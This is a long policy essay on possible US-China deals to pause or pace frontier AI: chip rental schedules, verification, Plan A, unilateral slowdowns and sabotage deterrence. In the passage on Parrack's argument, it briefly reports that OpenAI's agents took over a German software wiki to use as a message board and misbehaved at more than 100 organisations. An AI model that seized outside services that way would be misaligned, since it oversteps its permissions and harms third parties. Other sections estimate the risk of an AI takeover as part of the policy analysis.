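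Finally, Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which said that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. If so, a concession that kept the lead smaller could lower the risk of war while raising the risk of an AI accident.

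## How else could Beijing be persuaded to join?

Washington would probably do best to rent chips to China instead of selling them, with access lasting only as long as inspectors could confirm that China was keeping the pause. Pressure could help too, but only if Beijing knew that the pressure would end once it complied. Joint guidelines and parallel promises are easier to agree on but too weak to produce a pause by themselves.

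### Would threats work?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to win a deal that binds both countries.

Whatever Washington threatened to throttle, the threat would work only if China could escape the throttling by complying. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Beijing gets 3 if both countries pause and 4 if it races while America pauses. If throttling lowers China's payoff by 2 whenever it races, racing alone falls to 2 and pausing becomes the better choice. But if Washington throttles China whether or not it pauses, both payoffs fall by 2 and racing is still worth more.

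McGuire wants "maximum pressure", but he would keep the chip controls out of the talks, so China couldn't get them lifted by signing. He thinks Beijing would want a deal anyway if tighter controls stretched the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, because it would then see American AI as a grave threat and welcome even modest limits on it. He also expects Beijing to keep its promises, for fear that superior American models would help catch it cheating.

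IFP also thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months, and expects tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to add several more months. Those controls could also raise America's compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold.

Even if China got no new chips and American compute doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would take more than three years to grow from 10:1 to 100:1. If American compute doubled every six months, it would still take about 20 months. People who want a pause because they think dangerous AI is close may not have that long.

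A longer lead would also make Washington less interested in a deal, because a president with a two-year lead has little reason to accept limits that one with a three-month lead might welcome. McGuire says both countries will eventually have to cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. That is a reason to control who can use AI, but it doesn't require halting frontier development.

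### Would pressure harden Beijing's refusal?

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, and on 9 October China responded with export controls that also applied outside its borders (trade scholar Cui Fan, in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*). Washington soon suspended its rule. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing's controls on rare earths, which many industries need, "spooked" the Trump administration into a technology détente. China's curbs on critical minerals are also part of the impasse that Liu and Lee (2026) examine in *Strategic Stalemates*. Beijing may therefore expect Washington to back down from its next threat as well.

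Threats also confirm many Chinese strategists' belief that the US is trying to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say this is the aim both of Americans who want to slow AI down and of those who don't. Beall recounts in Townhall that he once told a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

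But pressure hasn't stopped Beijing from talking. China agreed to the AI dialogue after almost four years of chip controls, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them again. Beijing seems to negotiate under pressure it is used to but retaliate when that pressure suddenly increases.

NATO's 1979 decision on nuclear missiles is a good precedent for combining a threat with an offer. NATO decided to put new missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983. They returned in 1985, and two years later signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of weapon. So pressure can cause a walkout and still end in a deal, but this deal took eight years and a new Soviet leader.

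Other analysts would loosen the chip controls, or at least rely on them less. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warns that poorly designed controls have often backfired, and that Washington has to weigh controls against other interests, such as American companies' share of the world market. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone can't stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, lifting them would be worth less to Beijing than many Americans assume.

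Loosening the controls before a deal would waste the concession, though. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025 and, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, doesn't seem to have received anything from China in return. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between using the controls as a bargaining chip and enforcing them strictly, but presents a middle path as more likely than either. For someone who wants a pause, how strict the controls are matters less than whether Washington ties changes in them to what China does.

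### Renting instead of selling

Washington could pay in instalments for a pause, releasing each one after inspectors confirmed that China had taken a required step. It did something similar with Iran in 2014. Under an interim nuclear deal, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money over about six months, and some of the payments depended on inspectors confirming that it had diluted enriched uranium.

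Instalments become less effective near the end. Suppose China is due 12 monthly payments worth 1 point each, and secretly breaking the deal is worth 3 points more than keeping it. At the start China has 12 points to lose by cheating, but after the tenth payment it has only 2, which is less than it would gain. Washington can avoid this by renting China something for as long as the pause lasts, so that there is no last payment. Compute in foreign data centres suits this well because Washington can withdraw it quickly.

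Slow detection is another problem. If inspectors need four months to notice a violation, China collects four more monthly payments. Washington could hold each payment back for four months, but Beijing would then have to trust Washington to release it.

The following sequence shows how such a deal could work. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Stage | What both countries do | What China gets | What Washington risks | What Beijing risks |
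|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Declare their data centres and strongest models | A tariff cut | Little, since it can restore the tariff | Exposing smuggled chips and possible military targets |
| Months 4–6 | Let inspectors count the chips | Use of 100,000 H200s in monitored data centres in Malaysia | China moves its own chips to secret work | Depending on chips that Washington can cut off |
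| Months 7–18 | Stop developing stronger models | Use of another 100,000 H200s there | A larger secret project | America cheats, or leaves after an election |
| After month 18 | Renew the pause every six months | 25,000 H200s a month at monitored sites in China | China seizes the chips | Washington refuses to renew once China has fallen further behind |

Beijing takes the larger risk in the first stage. Washington can restore a tariff, but China can't take back the locations of its data centres once it has disclosed them. It would also have to admit to holding smuggled chips, which could help American prosecutors find the smugglers. Washington could promise not to use the declarations against anyone, and would have to reveal its own sites at the same time.

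In the second stage, the rented chips could help a secret project even if they did only permitted work. China could use them to run existing models for customers, which would free 100,000 chips at home. If China's compute equals that of 3 million H200s, as assumed earlier, the freed chips are 3.3% of the total. By the square-root rule, a secret project using them would make about 2.2 months of normal progress in a year. In the third stage, 200,000 freed chips would allow 3.1 months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep counting the chips in China as well as monitoring the foreign data centres.

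They would also have to check what the rented chips were being used for. IFP reports that the White House claimed Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand.

The last stage is the riskiest for Washington, because it can't cut off a chip in China the way it can cut off one in Malaysia. After eight months China would have 200,000 more chips at home, enough for the same 3.1 months of secret progress a year. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless they regularly get permission from abroad, but Beijing would probably object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Washington might do better to offer more rented compute instead of moving to this stage.

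AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a different safeguard, limiting sales to protect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It puts that ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and says the January rule could have allowed sales of as many as 2 million H200s. A limit based on the ratio would protect America's advantage in running AI, but it wouldn't do much about cheating, because a secret project's speed depends on how many chips China has, regardless of how many America has. If America doubled its compute, the limit would let China double its own, and any secret project could speed up.

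### What if China broke the deal?

Ideally, the payments would stop automatically after a violation, which would make the violation harder to ignore. American companies earning money from the rented chips would lobby to keep the customer, and a president might not want to admit that the deal had failed.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a rule like this, called snapback. Any major power in the deal could complain that Iran was breaking it. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single veto could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over the objections of Russia and China.

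Beijing probably wouldn't accept a rule that let its accuser decide whether it had broken the agreement. It might accept one based on simple facts, such as inspectors being refused entry to a declared site for 48 hours. It would also want an automatic right, for instance to resume training if Washington stopped the payments when no such event had occurred. This rule wouldn't cover a secret site that inspectors only suspected, so the two governments would still have to argue about the hardest cases.

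### Small steps and parallel promises

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both governments to meet regularly and share ways of testing and controlling models, with red lines perhaps to follow once there is some trust. They don't want this AI dialogue to involve bargaining, and they say Washington shouldn't even consider exchanging chips for Chinese restraint. They borrow from Matt Sheehan the idea of "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions because it considers them wise, whatever the other does.

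Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but neither made his commitment conditional on the other's. Similar statements about AI would need no concessions, inspectors or Senate vote. But McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

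Parallel restraint has worked well when both governments wanted the same thing anyway. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose track of its own.

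In an earlier case, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, also without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviets suddenly resumed and carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A parallel pause on AI would probably be more like this one, because each government would suspect it was losing something valuable by waiting.

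IFP would use the AI dialogue to prepare for firmer commitments. It wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for managing AI systems that do AI research, and to discuss which verification tools to use and who would audit. It points out that American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But several of the American signatories have since weakened their own promises, and IFP admits that a government might also claim to be managing the risks without doing so.

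The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes similar first steps, including a way to define urgent safety concerns. Definitions are useful when the two governments have an incident channel but no published rules on what counts as an incident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019, and the two have produced three reports on AI terminology. At that pace, small steps won't lead to a pause in time to matter. But they require little of either government and can show what the other is likely to accept, since a government that won't report an accident probably won't admit inspectors either.

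### Could Beijing be convinced of the danger?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If that is right, Beijing needs better information more than it needs concessions. The economics writer Noah Smith likewise argues that Beijing must first be convinced of the danger.

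Persuading Beijing that the risk is somewhat higher than it thinks may not be enough. By the earlier formula, a government that values winning twice as much as a pause keeps racing until it puts the risk of disaster above 50%. Getting such a government to raise its estimate from 5% to 30% would be a remarkable success, but the government would still keep racing.

Warnings can also have the opposite effect, because evidence that AI is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in a match in China. Two months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The government was already preparing the plan before the match, but many people in China still describe AlphaGo's victories as their Sputnik moment.

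American officials once tried this kind of persuasion on Moscow. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only make each side build more missiles. Kosygin angrily rejected the idea, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. By then Soviet experts had accepted McNamara's argument, but the United States had also started building its own defences, so persuasion and pressure probably both contributed.

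McGuire believes that American and Soviet leaders learned restraint from the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their nuclear talks had achieved nothing before the crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no such experience. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a verified slowdown begins after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to change people's minds. OpenAI's July accident apparently wasn't serious enough, since neither government proposed a pause after it.

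It also matters who warns Beijing about the risks. Chinese officials have good reason to distrust warnings from American companies that also want tighter chip controls, and a president who calls fears of extinction a "hoax" isn't a convincing messenger either. The officials are more likely to believe Chinese scientists who find dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. American labs could help by giving those scientists detailed accident reports.

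### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains one of the most detailed plans for a deal, a scenario called Plan A, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its compute, and then the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system that requires frontier labs to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the later stages. The two countries put nearly all their chips in data centres that the other can audit, and raise a limit on AI capability at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend up to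 ten years using it to solve alignment.

China would get American algorithms, time to catch up and an enforced tie in a race it is losing. This meets Goldstein and Salib's condition that a deal mustn't keep China in second place. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are also the terms Washington is most likely to reject, and that a deal which preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions. In reality, a president would probably accept a tie only if he thought winning the race was likely to end in disaster.

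The plan may also be too optimistic about hidden chips. It estimates that the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5% of the world's leading AI chips to remain unaccounted for. By the square-root rule, a secret project with that share would make about 2.7 months of progress a year instead of 1.5. Published algorithms would also help secret projects. A commenter on the plan worries that open research will produce an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. A co-author replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

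America and China would both keep building data centres under Plan A, so a collapse of the deal could set off a very fast race. To deter this, the plan relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips need regular "continue" messages from China to keep working. China would have to accept a similar vulnerability. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the compute the other had added since signing.

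The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would accept this. Radar can detect an incoming nuclear missile, but the two countries would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also use its power for other reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute. Beijing might also fear an unstable American president.

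The essay also objects that the plan has no real procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider this safe but American ones don't, and Xi and the US president shout at each other on the telephone until Xi agrees to a joint ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure.

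China may not think it needs such a deal. The essay points out that China leads the United States in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. The author conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but added that America would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

### A quick interim deal

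Plan A and most of the other proposals would need long negotiations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to come into force. But after a frightening AI accident, the two leaders might have only days to negotiate, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days.

In that case the two governments could agree to a short freeze and use the time to negotiate something better. Iran's interim nuclear deal worked this way. It was meant to last six months, and after several extensions it led to the full agreement of 2015. An interim freeze would offer China an immediate stop to American progress without requiring it to accept the most intrusive inspections first. The two governments would have to verify the freeze with spies, satellites, export records and whatever inspectors they could send at once.

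A quick freeze could still be expensive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if the two countries haven't prepared, each might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips because nobody could check how the chips were being used. American companies would lose the most income because they have far more chips. Preparing inspections in advance would make the offer much cheaper for Washington.

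Weak checks are less of a problem in a short freeze than in a long one. If China secretly used a quarter of its compute, the square-root rule implies it would progress at half its normal pace, gaining about six weeks of progress in a three-month freeze and a year's worth in a two-year freeze.

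## Could the United States slow down without a deal?

The United States could probably slow down without a deal, but only for about a year. American labs have enough spare compute to do less research without falling behind, as long as Washington keeps most advanced chips out of China and the labs stop spies from stealing their work. Forecasters who have modelled this option doubt that a year would be enough to make very powerful AI safe. But Beijing wouldn't have to agree to anything, so Washington wouldn't have to offer concessions.

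### Paying for safety with compute

Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is its lead in compute, which he puts at several years, rather than its lead in models, which is a few months. American labs could therefore give up some of their lead in models to work on safety, and rely on their extra chips to keep China from overtaking them.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so it could match the Chinese lab's total compute with 29% of its own chips. If their models were equally good, the two labs would then do research at about the same speed, and the American lab would have 71% of its chips left for safety, security and customers. If it instead used 57% of its chips, it would have twice the Chinese lab's compute for research. By the square-root rule, its research would then be about 40% faster, and 43% of its chips would be left.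 The 29% figure doesn't depend on the square-root rule, because equally good labs with equal compute should progress equally fast under any rule.

For example, American labs with a six-month lead could stop improving their models for three months. If Chinese labs kept up their present pace, the lead would fall to three months. The American labs could then restart with 29% of their chips without Chinese labs gaining on them through their own research.

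Parrack adds that pacing may slow America little, if at all, because racing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. But slower labs can have accidents too, and OpenAI has stayed near the front despite its setbacks, so this argument is weaker than the one about compute.

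The biggest difficulty is that American labs already do faster research and still haven't widened their lead, presumably because Chinese labs learn so much from them. Copying can bring Chinese labs level with American ones but not past them. If an American lab did research only as fast as a Chinese one, its remaining lead would therefore shrink towards zero. This is partly why Parrack wants American labs to use the extra time to protect themselves against espionage.

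### Pooling, leaks and accidents

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when America can't, export controls might fail, or America might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling would weaken his argument considerably. The table again assumes that the American lab holds 15% of American AI compute and that America has nine times as much compute as China.

| Chinese competitor | Share of the American lab's chips needed to match it |
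|---|---|
| Today's leading lab | 29% |
| A project with half of China's compute | 37% |
| A project with all of China's compute | 74% |
| The leading lab, if the national ratio fell to 2 to 1 | 129% |

Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American lab could match that amount with a small fraction of its own. On these assumptions, each lab would need 37% of its compute, which is more than a small fraction. If four American labs each did this, America would have about 14 times as much compute left for other uses as China, instead of the 17 times he calculates.

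*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that China's ability to concentrate compute matters more than its national total. It estimates that China has enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000 chips, like the one xAI built in Memphis, and might keep up as clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. But it predicts that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to match.

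Pooling would also leave China with less compute for other AI work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that China can already give individual high-priority projects enough compute, but that its limited total restricts how many models it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them. If one project took every chip, Alibaba and Tencent would have none left to serve their customers. Washington could respond by pooling American compute, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. But fierce competitors would then have to share their most valuable equipment.

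A failure of export controls would do more damage. If unlimited chip sales cut America's national compute advantage to 2 to 1, as in the most extreme case considered earlier, the leading American lab would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart and couldn't slow down at all without falling behind.

Analysts disagree about how close the controls are to failing. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, the London think tank Chatham House predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because enforcement is leaky. According to City Journal, the agency that enforces them has only 12 export control officers around the world, two of them for China. An Asia Society analysis argues instead that the controls are working and that others exaggerate how well Chinese chips have replaced American ones. City Journal also reports that DeepSeek had to delay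 a model after struggling to train it on Huawei's chips.

Sales large enough to bring the ratio to 2 to 1 would be hard to miss, so Washington should have time to react. Slow leaks are a bigger problem for a long slowdown than for a short one. A year of smuggling probably wouldn't erase a ninefold advantage, but by the early 2030s China may be making significant numbers of its own chips.

The lead in models is easier to lose by accident, because nobody knows exactly how large it is. AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8 months, and Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency at 6 to 9. If Washington thought the lead was nine months and gave up six of them by slowing down, but the lead was really four, the United States would end up two months behind. Washington might not notice at first if Chinese labs kept their best models private.

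America could then speed up again. If it still had its compute advantage, and neither country learned from the other, it would need a little over four months at full speed to make up the two months. But a better model can speed up research. If the Chinese lab's model sped up research more than 1.9 times as much as the American lab's model did, that would cancel out the American lab's advantage in chips. A two-month lead wouldn't do that today, but it might once AI systems do most of the research. Washington would therefore be wise to end the slowdown while it was still a few months ahead.

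### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. Because Chinese labs now get so much help from American work, the group thinks they would take about a year to catch up if America stopped completely, even though the American lead is only 4 to 8 months.

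Parrack's figures give nearly the same answer. If American labs do research 1.9 times as fast, Chinese labs working alone would need a little over 11 months to match six months of American progress. Both estimates depend on judgement, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. Chinese labs could catch up faster at first by learning from American models that were already public.

mtslive takes the idea further. If Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, slowing American labs might slow the whole world, with "no treaty required". The essay calls this speculation, and points out that Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use.

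*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy, "fast follow", that would make this more likely. China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, it would accept weaker models but use smuggled chips and stolen American advances to stay only a year or two behind. A country doing this has less to copy when the leader slows down. But it could change its strategy if it saw a chance to take the lead.

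Several kinds of evidence could help settle the question:

- **What happens when American releases stop.** If American labs released nothing new for six months and Chinese progress slowed a few months later, that would suggest dependence. If Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate, dependence would look weak. The model release that OpenAI cancelled in September is too small a test, because other American labs kept releasing models.
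- **Skills that American labs keep private.** If Chinese models became good at something that no public American model could do, Chinese labs must have developed it themselves or stolen it.
- **Paired training runs.** A lab could train the same model twice, leaving American models' answers out of one run, and compare the results. This would measure the effect of distillation but miss what Chinese researchers learn from American papers. The Chinese labs best placed to run the test have little reason to publish it.

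American labs could also slow their public releases without slowing their internal research. mtslive sees this as a way to preserve America's lead. Delaying releases might well slow Chinese labs, but it would do nothing to prevent accidents inside American ones.

### How much time would American rules buy?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers Washington four options:

1. Stop improving frontier models for a short time. Labs would have to use all of their compute to serve customers.
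2. Require labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
3. Let labs use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk for each lab, as judged by outside assessors.

The second option would discourage labs from passing off ordinary research as safety research by requiring them to publish the results and most of the code. A lab would pay for any discovery and then have to share it with its competitors, which unfortunately include Chinese labs.

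The third option, a ban on using the newest models for research, should appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They should expect to lose little from the ban, and if they are wrong, it would slow progress most when progress was most dangerous.

In the forecasters' example of the fourth option, racing gives a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rules cut this to around 40% while keeping America ahead of China. That 40% works out at roughly a 1% risk per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The forecasters think America can't aim for a much lower takeover risk on its own because domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

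Anthropic has already tried slowing down by itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

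Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run appears to do little to slow AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its researchers can keep testing ideas for the next model. The six weeks could still matter a great deal for security if they stop someone from stealing the model.

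| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for making models more capable | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

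Anthropic is experimenting with the 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that labs keep the waits as AI takes over more research, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would leave an American lab doing research about 10% slower than its Chinese counterpart, if both would otherwise use 64% of their compute for research. That is close to the speed at which Parrack thinks America can hold its position. Larsen and Dean don't think the resulting year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more lasting.

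### Could Beijing slow down for its own reasons?

AsiaOne reported that Amodei considers a joint pause less realistic than a scenario in which democracies tighten security and export controls while Beijing limits AI to protect the Communist Party's rule.

The United States has begun its half of this, though mostly through statements and proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay. Amodei says the White House's voluntary accord with technology companies recommends steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside the labs. The American Action Forum, a think tank, lists four bills that would tighten export controls: the Remote Access Security Act and the three that Amodei supports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be.

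Beijing has shown that it will sacrifice a business sector for political reasons. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and much of a very large industry disappeared within months. But the tutoring ban gave no foreign military an advantage, whereas slowing AI might. Beijing might restrict private AI companies to protect the Party while keeping a powerful project of its own.

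The two halves of Amodei's scenario also conflict. Tighter export controls would limit what Chinese labs can do, but they would give Beijing more reason to race by making it more afraid of falling behind. His scenario is most plausible if a serious accident in China frightens the leadership more than American AI does.

Without inspectors, Washington would struggle to tell whether Chinese labs had slowed down by choice, run short of chips or moved their research somewhere secret. Limits from Beijing on the size of training runs would be a good sign, as would a rule requiring approval before AI systems could do AI research, but stricter rules on what chatbots may say would show very little.

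### Stop first or build first?

Another way to act alone is SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which someone who thinks a lab is recklessly building dangerous AI stops working on it and warns the public. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues against this approach in "Against SURA". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doesn't want campaigners to concentrate on unilateral stopping.

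He wants to keep a fallback he calls Plan C. The more careful labs would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then hold it back while they made it safer. They would release it just before less careful competitors overtook them. Their researchers could study the dangerous model itself, and the slowdown would come when extra time is probably most useful.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), on Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's blog, objects that this is in practice the same as racing. The people doing it think they are the good guys, so they speed up to have time for safety later. Mowshowitz thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

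Plan C differs from an ordinary race only if the labs stop when they get ahead, but several have weakened their promises to pause. A lab that stopped alone would also have very little time, because its American competitors are usually close behind. If all the leading American labs stopped together, they could use their whole lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But until they stopped, Beijing would see only a race. The finished model would also be a very attractive target for Chinese spies, and its theft could end the plan.

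Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which a lab stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. Governments could do something similar. A three-month American halt would shorten the American lead by about 1.6 months if Chinese labs had only their own research to draw on, and by three months if they kept up their present pace. Washington would learn whether Beijing was willing to respond, which it has not learned from two years of preliminary talks.

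Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, before any deal, to buy time and show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Irving warns, though, that companies aren't used to acting on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond. Governments aren't much better at it, and a president would have to decide whether a vague statement from Beijing justified another three months of pause.

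### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a harsher way to restrain AI without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one country seems about to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A rival might first spy on a training run or secretly corrupt it, then hack data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, all of them should be deterred from trying to sprint ahead.

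MAIM requires no concessions, but it would currently restrain the United States more than China, because the country in the lead is the obvious target for sabotage. It would in effect give Beijing a veto over the most ambitious American projects.

Peter Wildeford has argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, because governments can't clearly see how far a rival has got or be confident that an attack would stop it. Analysts at RAND also criticised the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack, whereas under MAIM a government attacks before its rival has attacked anyone. If both governments expect this, each may want to strike early. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence can work without precise red lines, and that AI labs are fairly easy to spy on.

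The history of sabotage partly supports the critics. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme. Threats against large data centres could similarly push governments towards smaller, hidden ones. Pacing would make sabotage less likely, because a country visibly holding back would give its rivals less reason to attack.

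### The case against slowing down alone

Many opponents of slowing down think America shouldn't risk any of its lead. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles during the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.

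This argument should worry anyone who wants to use up the whole lead, but it is less convincing against using part of it. The leader's advantage hasn't compounded this way so far, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones for years. If it starts to compound, America will benefit first, as long as it is still ahead and has more chips. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, which gives Brose a stake in the argument but doesn't make him wrong.

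Fear of falling behind can mislead governments too. In 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a presidential campaign issue. By 1961, satellites had helped show that America was well ahead. An essay in Lawfare similarly calls it a fallacy that America can't safely regulate AI because China won't.

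A better argument for opponents, based on the forecasters' own numbers, is that a one-year American slowdown would use up most of the lead and still leave a large risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. A smaller lead could also weaken Washington's position in later talks, because Beijing has less reason to accept limits when it has nearly caught up.

The strength of this argument depends on what else Washington could do with its lead. If Washington could soon trade the lead for a Chinese promise to stop, it should keep as much of the lead as possible. If no deal is coming, the lead helps safety mainly by giving time to work on alignment. In the AI Futures Project's example, that time cuts the risk of a takeover from 75% to around 40%.
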